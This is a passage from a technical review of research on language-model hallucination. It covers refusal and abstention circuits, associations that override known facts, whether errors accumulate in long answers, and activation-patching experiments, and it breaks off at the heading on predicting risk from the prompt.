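The circuit suggests that pretraining leaves the model with a tendency to guess, as with Batkin and pickleball, and that assistant training adds a tendency to decline. The model would then answer a question about an invented person when the tendency to decline is too weak or when other features override it. For example, the name "Orla Pensett" might partly activate features for real botanists. This is a conjecture, because the natural hallucination that Lindsey and colleagues traced involved a real, familiar name.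 Taken literally, their circuit predicts that an assistant will decline when a name is completely unfamiliar. Confident answers about invented people would then mean that the tendency to decline is weak or absent in some models.

At least one model does seem to fail to recognise what it does not know. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions under greedy decoding. The model declined 147 of them, all about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all the questions about that period mention a year. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars (Rod Steiger), although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that this model's refusals depend on cues that a question is about recent events, not on uncertainty about the answer.

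Claude's refusals also depend on more than its knowledge. Anthropic reports in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread that playing a child strengthens Claude's "I don't know" response, even when the model knows the answer.

### Measurements on newer models

The most extensive follow-up covers ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured each model's preference before it wrote a token:

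Δ = z_answer − z_abstain

The first term is the score of the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer, and the second is the score of the highest-scoring token that would begin an abstention. Scores are logarithmic, so the difference between them, Δ, corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, so the top answering token was about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining one.

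If Δ is positive, greedy decoding begins with an answering token. The sign of Δ matched what the model did in its complete response 97.6% of the time. On average, Δ was lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable ones. That share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

This supports the view that the problem exists before the model generates its first token. Decoding can still matter when Δ is small, because sampling may then pick either an answering or an abstaining opening. Δ compares only the most likely token of each kind, so it understates the probability of abstaining when that probability is split among several openings.

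Nguyen and colleagues gave each part of the network an adjustable gate to find which parts were responsible. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates towards open or towards closed. They counted a part as important if its gate resisted that push. A median of 5.2% of the parts met this criterion. The parts that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention tended to act in later layers, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering.

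That order seems to be the reverse of Claude's, where declining comes first and recognising a name suppresses it. But the two studies cover different models and kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or whose accompanying text left out the necessary information, so a familiar name would not make them answerable.

One of their own tests also counts against the idea that the abstention signal is merely too weak. If it were, amplifying the parts of the models that produce it should make them abstain more often on unanswerable questions. Even 1,000-fold amplification left the rate of unsupported answers largely unchanged. Tenfold amplification of the parts that favour answering did nearly eliminate wrongful refusals, so the evidence for a causal role is better for those parts.

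Kazei tested more directly whether the internal state has an effect apart from the words it leads the model to write. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations in a "refusal" direction before the first token turned most of its wrong answers into openings typical of a refusal, often beginning with "As". These pushes were no larger than the activation itself, and so gentler than those in the Gemma experiments. The opposite push turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control whether the model attempts an answer rather than what it knows.

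However, only about a third of the new openings led to actual refusals. In the rest, the model went back to giving an answer. When Kazei simply forced the opening words and left the activations alone, the refusal rate was the same, about one in three. For this model, changing the internal state achieved nothing that changing the first words did not. The result is also awkward for a strong theory of commitment, because most of the forced openings failed to commit the model to declining. (An opening such as "As of 2023" can lead to a refusal or to an answer, so it may be a weak commitment in the first place.)

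### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Ferrando and colleagues found their components with tools trained on the base version of Gemma, but the same components controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that pretraining produces a signal for unfamiliar names and that fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse when that signal is present. Fine-tuning could also teach a model to answer in those cases.

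Suppose developers fine-tune a model on biographies of obscure people who were not in its pretraining data. Even if the biographies are accurate, the training rewards the model for giving details about people it does not know. The model may learn those particular facts, or it may learn to give details about unfamiliar people in general. In the second case, it would also give details about an unfamiliar person such as Orla Pensett.

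*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites Gekhman and colleagues (2024) for the related claim that models have difficulty learning new facts during fine-tuning. That difficulty doesn't by itself show that training a model on new facts makes it invent others. A causal test has to keep the number of fine-tuning examples fixed, vary the share of facts that are new to the model, and count errors on separate questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning.

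Developers can also use fine-tuning to make models more likely to decline when they don't know the answer. According to Kazei, when Meta trained Llama 3, it found questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and generated refusals for them. Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which says that adding examples of refusals improved factuality. These reports show that developers believe such examples matter, but the reports don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts.

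### When a stronger association wins

A model may also produce the wrong fact because the words in the prompt are more strongly linked to it than to the right one. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* measures the link between some tokens s in the input and some tokens o in the output as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in the output | s in the input) / P(o in the output)]

If "Elton John" appeared in 1% of all outputs but in 5% of those that followed a mention of The Lion King (again invented figures), Ψ would be log 5, or about 1.6. Assuming the links are independent, their strengths can be added. If the right and wrong answers are otherwise equally common, the one with the higher total is the more probable output.

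In one example, Olmo-7B completes a text about a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". The right answer is Elvis Crespo, but the model writes Elton John, who was not born there, because "successful singer" and "El" together outweigh "born in New York". When the combined weight of the cues is about equal for two answers, the study attributes the error to the randomness of decoding, so the selection claim could still explain these cases.

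To find the tokens responsible for a hallucination, the study randomly replaced parts of the prompt and looked for the combination of tokens that most reliably produced the same false output. It then put that combination into new contexts. With half of the original tokens kept, the hallucination reappeared 46.5% of the time on average in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% in Olmo-7B. With the best competing method, the rates were 19.8% for the Llama model and 27.5% for Olmo-7B.

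For instance, when given a link to one research paper, GPT-4o described a different, much better-known paper about a training algorithm called Adam. It also named the Adam paper when a similar link followed a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

Changing the prompt is an intervention, so these results are good evidence that particular words trigger particular falsehoods. The claim that the links come from training rests on a correlation. The more often a false output appeared in documents containing its trigger in Olmo's public training data, the more reliably the trigger tended to reproduce the hallucination (a correlation of 0.72). Nobody removed those documents and retrained the model to see whether the error disappeared.

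The experiments changed only the user's prompt. In principle, tokens the model has already written could also act as triggers, so the theory is compatible with the decoding loop contributing to hallucination.

### Errors about facts the model knows

The familiar-name circuit can't explain snowballed claims such as the one about John P. Hale's time at law school, which GPT-4 made up and then rejected in a new session. Associations could explain such errors if they sometimes override a fact that the model can state correctly in other contexts.

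Hu and colleagues test this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks the model to choose. A question might describe a major physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offer Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. A model might choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with the theory, even though the question rules him out. The researchers also ask separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, and they keep web search turned off throughout.

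| Model and thinking setting | Error rate | Both facts known | Error rate when both known | Share of errors with both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
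| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

In six of the eight settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in more than half of the cases where it made an error. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but ignorance alone is unlikely to explain so many of these errors. (Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the others.) When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six settings produced no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare the facts when the prompt supplied them, but often failed to recall and apply them in the original question.

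Hu and colleagues explain this by the frequency of associations in pretraining. In their mathematical model, a language model gives the wrong answer if that answer's association was sufficiently more common than the right answer's. The basic version assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two answers, so it leaves out the information that should decide between them. A more general version lets the prompt change their relative plausibility to a limited extent.

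The simplest form of the frequency explanation fails. The wrong candidate was more famous than the right one in 61.3% of questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 on its high setting was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% when it was not. Hu and colleagues suggest that the link between a person and a particular award or institution matters more than fame. They could not measure how common those links were in the training data, and they describe their evidence as behavioural, not mechanistic.

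They also wrote 500 questions about everyday situations in which an obvious association points to the wrong action. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Since the prompt contains everything the model needs, these are reasoning errors more than hallucinations, but they show that an association can still lead to the wrong answer.

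More thinking reduced Claude's error rate on the scientist questions by about three quarters, and DeepSeek's reasoning mode reduced its error rate by nearly as much. More thinking helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and Gemini not at all. So Claude's and DeepSeek's first responses often did not reflect what they could work out, and the tokens they wrote before answering could change the answer.

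## Whether errors accumulate as an answer gets longer

Missing knowledge and misleading associations can explain why a single claim is false. A long answer contains dozens of claims, and each one becomes part of the prefix for the next. If a false claim makes further false claims more likely, a small initial error rate could become a large one as the answer gets longer.

### The exponential argument

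Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a 2023 post that models that write one token at a time are "exponentially diverging and doomed". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, summarise the argument in a formula. If each token has a probability e of being an error, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, the probability is 37% for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.7% for one of 500 tokens, which is about a page.

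The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent. It also assumes that the model can't recover, so a single wrong token ruins the answer.

Even if all this were true, a model wouldn't necessarily get less accurate as it writes. The formula gives the chance that an answer contains no errors, which falls with length even when the error rate stays the same. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with sixty claims will then be free of errors less than 5% of the time, but its factual precision will still average 95%, the same as for an answer with six claims.

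Assuming independence also rules out snowballing, because it means that one false claim has no effect on the next. If errors cluster, more answers are error-free at the same average error rate. For example, if 1% of tokens are wrong but all the errors occur in one answer out of ten, the other nine answers are correct at any length. The amplification claim therefore depends on whether the share of false claims rises during an answer, and whether earlier false claims cause the rise.

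Arbuzov and colleagues reply to LeCun that tokens are not equally important. They distinguish key tokens, such as those that state a fact or make a logical connection, from tokens that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and non-key tokens. They estimate that about 9% of tokens are key, based on a study of how many tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context.

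This distinction alone changes the estimate little. Suppose 1% of all tokens are wrong, as before, but all the errors fall on key tokens. About 11% of the key tokens are then wrong, and a 500-token answer, which has 45 of them, is correct about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% under LeCun's formula.

The reply works only if the average error rate is lower than LeCun assumed, or if k grows more slowly than the answer does. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that k may even stop growing, because a long argument depends on a limited number of decisions. This is less plausible for a biography, where nearly every sentence adds a date, a place or a job. They cite as partial evidence a method that compressed a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, but that result concerns how much a model needs to read, not how many facts it has to state. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured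 k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

### Exposure bias and self-recovery

Exposure bias is a reason to expect the error rate to rise as an answer gets longer, because each error could move the prefix further from the human-written text the model was pretrained on.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put limits on this effect with a result from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn to copy an expert. Let ε be the model's average error per token on human-written prefixes, T the length of the text, and R the total error when the model continues from its own text. Then

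Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The total error is at the lower limit if the model does as well on its own prefixes as on human ones. It reaches the upper limit only in the worst case, where early mistakes make everything after them wrong.

They tested this on a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. The total error grew faster than the length, and they describe the growth as near-quadratic. The total error was 61% above the lower limit with greedy decoding, 70% with beam search, and 39% with plain sampling. These increases are substantial, but they leave the total far below the upper limit, which at 512 tokens is 512 times the lower one.

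"Error" here means the gap between the model's next-token distribution and that of a reference model, a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia, rather than a false statement. Much of the trouble with greedy decoding was repetition, as in a passage that repeatedly stated that a blockade was broken on 23 December. Lee and colleagues found the reverse ranking of decoding methods for factual errors, with greedy decoding doing better than nucleus sampling, so a text can evidently move away from human writing without becoming less factual.

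An earlier experiment found almost no accumulation. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a transformer the first 20 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, followed by either the real continuation or one the model had written. They compared what the model wrote next. If errors accumulate, the model should write better after the human-written prefix, and the difference should grow as the prefix gets longer.

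On automatic measures of text quality, continuations of human-written prefixes had an advantage of about 1% or less, which hardly changed as the prefix grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters, using a scale from 0 to 5, scored these continuations about 1% higher for quality and 3% higher for consistency with the context, and these differences also showed no clear growth with prefix length.

The model even partly recovered from damaged prefixes. Intact prefixes had an advantage of 6% to 10% over shuffled ones on one measure, but this advantage shrank as the model generated more text. He et al. call this self-recovery and conclude that researchers may have overestimated exposure bias.

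The model recovered only its fluency. In one sample, it continued its own text about the air force officer Frank Headlam with claims that he was chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flew Japanese Zero fighters. A rater who judges whether a passage is grammatical, informative and logical could give this a good score without knowing whether it is true.

The two experiments are also hard to compare. One measured texts of up to 512 tokens, and the other measured prefixes of mostly 60 tokens or fewer. Both used models that were much smaller than today's chatbots and had no assistant training, and neither counted false claims.

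### False claims in longer biographies

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted the errors in answers of different lengths. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, with greedy decoding, and varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Their program split each biography into separate claims, checked them against Wikipedia, and searched Google for any that Wikipedia did not support.

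Factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The program agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of a sample of 786 claims, so it makes mistakes more often than GPT-4o seems to. If these mistakes are equally common at every length, they don't explain the decline. But longer biographies may contain more obscure details that are true but hard to find online, which would make the decline look larger than it is.

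Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations: that earlier errors cause later ones, that a long prefix is harder for the model to use, and that the model runs out of reliable facts. To test for error propagation, they first wrote each biography as a series of zeros for supported claims and ones for unsupported claims. They then calculated how strongly each value was related to the value k places later:

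rₖ = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the value for claim t and x̄ is the average for the biography. The result, called the autocorrelation, was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. A claim was therefore slightly more likely to be unsupported if the one just before it was, but there was no sign that errors built up over the whole text.

Neighbouring errors could also have a common cause, such as a period of someone's life that the model has little information about. To test whether the first error itself leads to later ones, Zhao and colleagues changed the first sentence by hand. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943 and had GPT-4o continue the text.

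| First sentence | Its own precision | Precision of second sentence | Precision of all later sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4o wrote it | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false opening lowered the precision of the second sentence by half a percentage point and did not lower the precision of the rest of the answer. GPT-4o made an average of about 60 further claims after the original sentence and 59 after the false one, which works out to between five and six unsupported claims in each case.

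This is the kind of intervention needed to test the amplification claim, and the result goes against that claim. The result also counts against the unreliable-author explanation, which predicts more mistakes after an obvious one.

The falsification was small, though. Even the falsified sentences were 83% accurate, because other facts in them, such as Ford being an American actor, were still true. A birth date that is wrong by a day and a year may be weak evidence of carelessness. It also has few consequences for the rest of a biography, so the self-delusion theory would not predict many further errors either.

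Zhao and colleagues tested the second explanation, that a long prefix is harder to use, by asking for a section on a person's early life followed by 200 words on their career. They varied the length of the first section and checked only the second. When the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section went from 92.50% to 92.26%. With a section on personal life instead, precision rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%.

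This is also indirect evidence against error propagation, because a longer first section usually contains more false claims, yet these didn't make the career section less accurate.

### Running out of reliable facts

Zhao and colleagues prefer "facts exhaustion" as the explanation. In a short answer the model can include only the facts it has learned best, while a longer answer forces it to add details in which it has lower confidence.

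They tested this by keeping the length of each text the same and changing the number of topics it covered. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in response to a separate prompt, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word texts, each with 200 words on early life and 200 on career. Both conditions produced 400 words on each topic, but only the first required the model to write all 400 in a single text.

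Precision was 86.0% when each text had one topic and 88.3% when it had two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%, and the remaining pair of topics gave a similar difference. This gain of two to three percentage points is large compared with the four-point decline between short and long biographies, although the prompts were different.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows that running out of facts can't explain every error. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru stated that he became chief justice of Andhra Pradesh's high court in 2009, which they count as false. The 100-word version had dated the start of his term to February 2010, so the model had not run out of facts about the appointment.

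They also can't observe which facts GPT-4o knows, so they can only infer exhaustion from its answers, and it may work differently in other models. But a study of image descriptions supports the idea. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues tested three models that take images as well as text. When these models describe a photograph, they tend to mention objects that aren't in it towards the end of the description.

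Zheng and colleagues reduced how much the model had left to describe. In one test, they cropped each image to about a third of its area. In another, they put two sentences about the image in the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. Hallucinated objects appeared earlier in both tests, and adding more sentences to the prompt made them appear earlier still.

Neither change put a false claim into the prefix, so error propagation can't explain why the hallucinations appeared earlier. The models seem to have had fewer real objects left to mention and to have named likely ones instead.

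Zheng and colleagues also asked for a description of each image with five different prompts. About 70% of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in at least two of the five descriptions. These objects recurred even though the words before them differed, which suggests that they depended more on the image than on the path decoding had taken.

In these experiments, the error rate rises with answer length even if no false claim causes another. The errors come from having to continue after reliable facts run out, so a model that ended its answer at that point would avoid many of them without any new knowledge.

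### Whether larger models accumulate errors faster

Chakrabarti reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint. It argues that false claims cause further false claims, and that the effect gets stronger as models grow. The evidence comes from open models of up to 32 billion parameters, run without thinking. A version of Claude with web search checked the models' claims.

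Chakrabarti defines "degradation" as the relative increase in the rate of false claims from the start to the end of an answer. The table shows the results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. The end rates and the rises in percentage points are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | False claims at start | False claims at end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
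|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 152.8% |

The relative rise is eleven times as large for the largest model as for the smallest. But the largest model is more accurate throughout, and its answers contain fewer false claims at the end than the 1.7-billion-parameter model's do at the start. In percentage points, the rise is greatest for the 4-billion-parameter model.

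Much of the trend in the last column is arithmetic. Chakrabarti models the decline in terms of odds, the ratio of false claims to true ones. For models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, these odds grow by a factor of roughly 2.2 to 3.1 over an answer, with no steady trend by model size. The same growth in odds causes a much larger relative increase in the error rate when that rate starts low. If the odds grow by a factor of 2.7, an error rate of 50% rises by just under half, to 73%, while an error rate of 10% more than doubles, to 23%.

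The figures therefore show that long answers get worse in models of every size, but not that larger models are less reliable. They don't show why answers get worse either, because exhaustion would also make the later claims less accurate.

Chakrabarti's first evidence that errors cause errors comes from pairs of neighbouring claims. In answers that contained both true and false claims, a claim by Qwen3-8B was false 29% of the time after a true claim and 50% of the time after a false one, a ratio of 1.71. For Qwen3-0.6B, the rates were 74% and 80%, a ratio of 1.08. The ratio also stayed above one with greedy decoding, so the clustering of false claims doesn't come from random sampling.

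These ratios are closer to the GPT-4o results than they look. The difference between the two rates roughly equals the autocorrelation of neighbouring claims. This difference is 0.06 for the smallest model and 0.20 or 0.21 for the next three sizes, compared with about 0.1 for GPT-4o. By this measure too, the effect stops growing after 1.7 billion parameters.

Restricting the comparison to mixed answers removes those that are entirely true or entirely false, but it doesn't remove differences within an answer. For example, several claims in a row are likely to be wrong in a paragraph on an obscure part of the topic. The direct test would replace a false claim with a true one and check whether the next claim is more likely to be true, but Chakrabarti reports no such test.

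Even if the whole difference were causal, the effect would fade quickly. For Qwen3-8B, a false claim would raise the risk of error by 21 percentage points for the next claim, about four points (21% of 21) for the one after that, and about one point for the third. An answer that began with a true claim would get close to its long-run error rate of 37% within three claims. But Chakrabarti finds that false claims become more common at a roughly steady rate until the end of the answer, so an effect between neighbouring claims can't account for most of the rise.

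### An intervention guided by a stronger model

The preprint's strongest evidence is an experiment that changes the decoding. It starts from the disagreement between the model and a larger one from the same family:

δ(x) = log p_small(x) − log p_large(x)

This is positive for a token that the smaller model considers more likely than the larger one does. The average of δ over the tokens that the smaller model might write, μ, measures how far apart the two models are overall. The variance of δ measures how unevenly they disagree from token to token, and Chakrabarti calls it decoding risk:

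E[δ²] = μ² + Var[δ]

After the first false claim in an answer, the smaller model's uncertainty falls by half in less than a token, while the risk takes three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti infers that the model soon becomes confident again while the risk is still elevated. But three to five tokens are only a few words, and a typical claim in these answers is about thirty tokens long. For Qwen3-8B, the square root of the variance was 0.75 before the false claim and levelled off at 0.82 after it, a small but lasting increase.

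In the experiment, the larger model follows the text as the smaller one writes it. When the larger model strongly prefers a token that the smaller one underrates, the procedure changes the smaller model's distribution for two tokens:

q(x) ∝ p_small(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The first term in the brackets makes a token less likely the further its δ is from the average, and λ sets how strongly. The second term keeps the average disagreement at μ, so only the variance changes. Chakrabarti argues that this isolates decoding risk and doesn't simply give the smaller model the larger one's answer.

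With the best setting for each model, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%, and for OLMo-3-7B from 60.6% to 39.4%. Increasing the variance didn't help the Qwen and OLMo models, which suggests that disturbing the text arbitrarily isn't enough to produce the benefit.

An invented example shows what the procedure takes from the larger model. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in" and the procedure halves the variance. Probabilities are in percent.

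| Next token | Smaller model | Larger model | δ | Smaller model after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 60 | −0.69 | 6 |
| December | 40 | 35 | 0.13 | 75 |
| 2021 | 30 | 5 | 1.79 | 18 |

(The last column adds up to 99 because of rounding.)

The larger model gives the correct year the highest probability, yet that year becomes much less likely, so Chakrabarti is right that the procedure doesn't copy the larger model's answer. But the false year also becomes less likely. The smaller model gave both years the same probability, so the false year becomes less likely only because the larger model gives it a low probability.

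The procedure therefore does import knowledge, both about which tokens to avoid and about when to intervene. It intervenes only where the larger model assigns high probability to something and the smaller one does not. A better control would use a second model with no more knowledge than the first. If hallucinations still fell by half, the reduction would have to come from the variance itself.

The answers may also have become vaguer, which would give the model fewer chances to be wrong. In the example, "December" postpones the choice of a year. The number of claims stayed within 10% of the original, but Chakrabarti did not measure how specific they were.

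The samples were also small, with about 20 answers for each Qwen and OLMo model, and the best setting was chosen after the results were known. Chakrabarti calls the reduction a ceiling for methods of this kind, not something a developer could use in practice.

A further test applied the change only between a false claim and the next one. In 21% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the setting, the second claim was then no longer false. But the sample included only cases where the second claim had originally been false, so any change that led the model to word that claim differently would have corrected some of them by chance. In mixed answers from Qwen3-8B, half of the claims that follow a false one are true anyway. The result is therefore not direct evidence that the effect passes from one claim to the next.

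### Whether later claims have to support earlier ones

The results of the biography experiments and the snowballing experiments may both be right, because the first error has different consequences in each. A model that has wrongly answered "Yes" to a question about flights can only justify the answer with a flight that doesn't exist. The rest of a biography of Harrison Ford doesn't have to justify his date of birth, and the list of his films is the same whether he was born in 1942 or 1943.

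If this is the explanation, errors should spread to the claims that depend on them. A false birth year might lead to a wrong age at a first marriage, while a false profession would affect most of the text. The extreme case is a biography of an invented person, such as Orla Pensett. All the model's specific claims about her are false, so the error rate is at its maximum from the first sentence and doesn't rise as the text goes on.

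In a running sum, such as those tested in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), one wrong addition leaves the total wrong even if the model does every later addition correctly. LeCun's formula fits this kind of task quite well, because only a second mistake that cancels the first can correct the total. By that formula, a model with 99% accuracy at each step would have the right total after 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

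The formula leaves out the self-conditioning seen in the same experiments, where earlier mistakes led to new ones that didn't support them. But that effect disappeared when the models thought before answering, and GPT-4o's biographies showed no sign of it after a false first sentence, so it doesn't seem to be a general result of feeding a model's output back into it.

An experiment could distinguish self-conditioning from errors that spread through dependence by planting one of two kinds of falsehood in a biography. One kind is central, such as calling a judge a chemist, and the other is isolated, such as a wrong middle name. If errors spread only through dependence, the wrong middle name should cause almost no further errors.

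The results would have to separate dependent claims from unrelated ones, which Zhao and colleagues did not do. With about 60 claims after the first sentence, one more error about someone's age would lower the average precision by less than two percentage points. Their data could contain an effect that small, hidden by chance differences in the other claims.

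## Whether the hallucination is settled before the answer begins

An experimenter can test whether an error was bound to occur by sampling many answers to the same prompt. If some answers are true and others false, which one the user gets depends on the random choice of tokens. If every answer is false, that choice makes little difference, and the cause lies in the prompt and the model. Planting a false sentence in an answer tests something else, which is how an error affects the text after it.

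Neither result is conclusive. Sampling can easily miss a rare true answer. If all 20 sampled answers are false, the probability of a true one could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If all 1,000 are false, the limit is about 0.3%. A mixture of true and false answers doesn't show that the model knew the truth, because some guesses are right.

### One prompt, twenty samples

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The 61 prompts were mostly unfinished sentences that invite a false continuation, and the model completed each one 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. A program classified the completions by searching for words typical of a correct or a false answer. Akarlar counted 27 prompts as giving both outcomes, meaning that at least two completions were correct and at least two were false.

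| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Gave both outcomes | Correct samples | False samples | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 14 | 4 | 16% | 23% | 61% |
| False premise | 14 | 12 | 34% | 50% | 17% |
| Invented person, place or theory | 22 | 8 | 9% | 89% | 2% |
| Common misconception | 3 | 1 | 82% | 12% | 7% |
| Several facts in a chain | 4 | 0 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 55% | 9% | 36% |

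(The percentages come from adding up the counts for each prompt. Akarlar's summary gives 13 false-premise prompts with both outcomes, but the individual counts give 12, which fits the total of 27.)

When a prompt contained a false premise, random sampling often determined whether the model hallucinated. Given "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," the model corrected the mistake in 10 samples and went along with it in the other 10. Sampling mattered much less when the prompt was about something invented. Akarlar counts 9 of those 22 prompts as always hallucinated and none as always correct. The model made up the contents of the nonexistent Edict of Valstrom in 19 of 20 samples.

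The model got some simple facts right in some samples and wrong in others. It completed a sentence about the capital of Myanmar correctly, with Naypyidaw, in only 3 samples, and gave a false answer such as Yangon in 17. For Kazakhstan, it was right 13 times and wrong 4 times. But the program could not classify most of the completions about US presidents and chemical elements, so the first row of the table is weak evidence of how often the model gets simple facts wrong.

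Akarlar also measured when the correct and false runs separate. Their next-token distributions were identical before the first token, because the prompts were identical, and differed sharply right after it for 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar interprets this as an immediate commitment to truth or falsehood, but any model will predict different text after different first tokens, such as "Naypyidaw" and "Yangon", and in that example the first word is already the answer. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the effects of the separation, not its cause.

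### Swapping activations between true and false runs

The next experiment used activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations from one run into another. Akarlar took a correct run, replaced its activation at one layer and one token with the activation from a false run of the same prompt, and let the model continue. Akarlar also did the reverse, patching an activation from a correct run into a false one.

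Patches applied just after the first token corrupted runs most often at layer 20, where they turned 87.5% of correct runs false. They repaired runs most often at layer 24, where they turned 33.3% of false runs correct. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% for corruption and 16.0% for repair. Akarlar compares hallucination to a basin that is easy for a model to enter and hard to leave.

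Akarlar compared the best repair result with two controls. Sampling the same prompts again gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time, and patching in an activation from a correct run of a different prompt gave one 12.5% of the time. The best result differs significantly from the first control (p = 0.025) but narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance against the second (p = 0.056).

Corruption has no such control, although the model often hallucinated on these prompts anyway. By the individual counts, 55% of samples from the 27 prompts with both outcomes were false. The patching used only eight of these prompts, and they were probably harder than the rest. New samples from the eight were correct 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for the whole group. If a patch only disrupted the correct run and the model then started afresh, more than half of the runs might well become false. The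 average corruption rate of 68.5% is not clearly higher than that. So false answers may seem more stable mainly because they were already more common.

A fairer comparison would be to patch a correct run with an activation from another correct run and count how often the answer becomes false. It would also need more trials. Each figure for a single layer comes from 24 trials, three for each of the eight prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for the 87.5% runs from 69% to 96%. Akarlar picked the best of 28 layers without correcting for the number of comparisons, and describes those results as exploratory.

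The measured rates are very noisy. The patch that had corrupted 87.5% of runs corrupted only 58.3% in another part of the study. Three measurements of the repair rate at the same layer and token gave 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5%. Akarlar concludes that repair takes sustained intervention, because the rate rose from 12.5% with a patch at one token to 33.3% with patches at four. If the true rate for one token is 29.2%, the rise is only about 4 percentage points.

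The patch also replaces the activation at the answer's first token, which carries information about what that token is. Part of the effect may therefore amount to swapping one first token for another.

### Predicting the risk from the prompt

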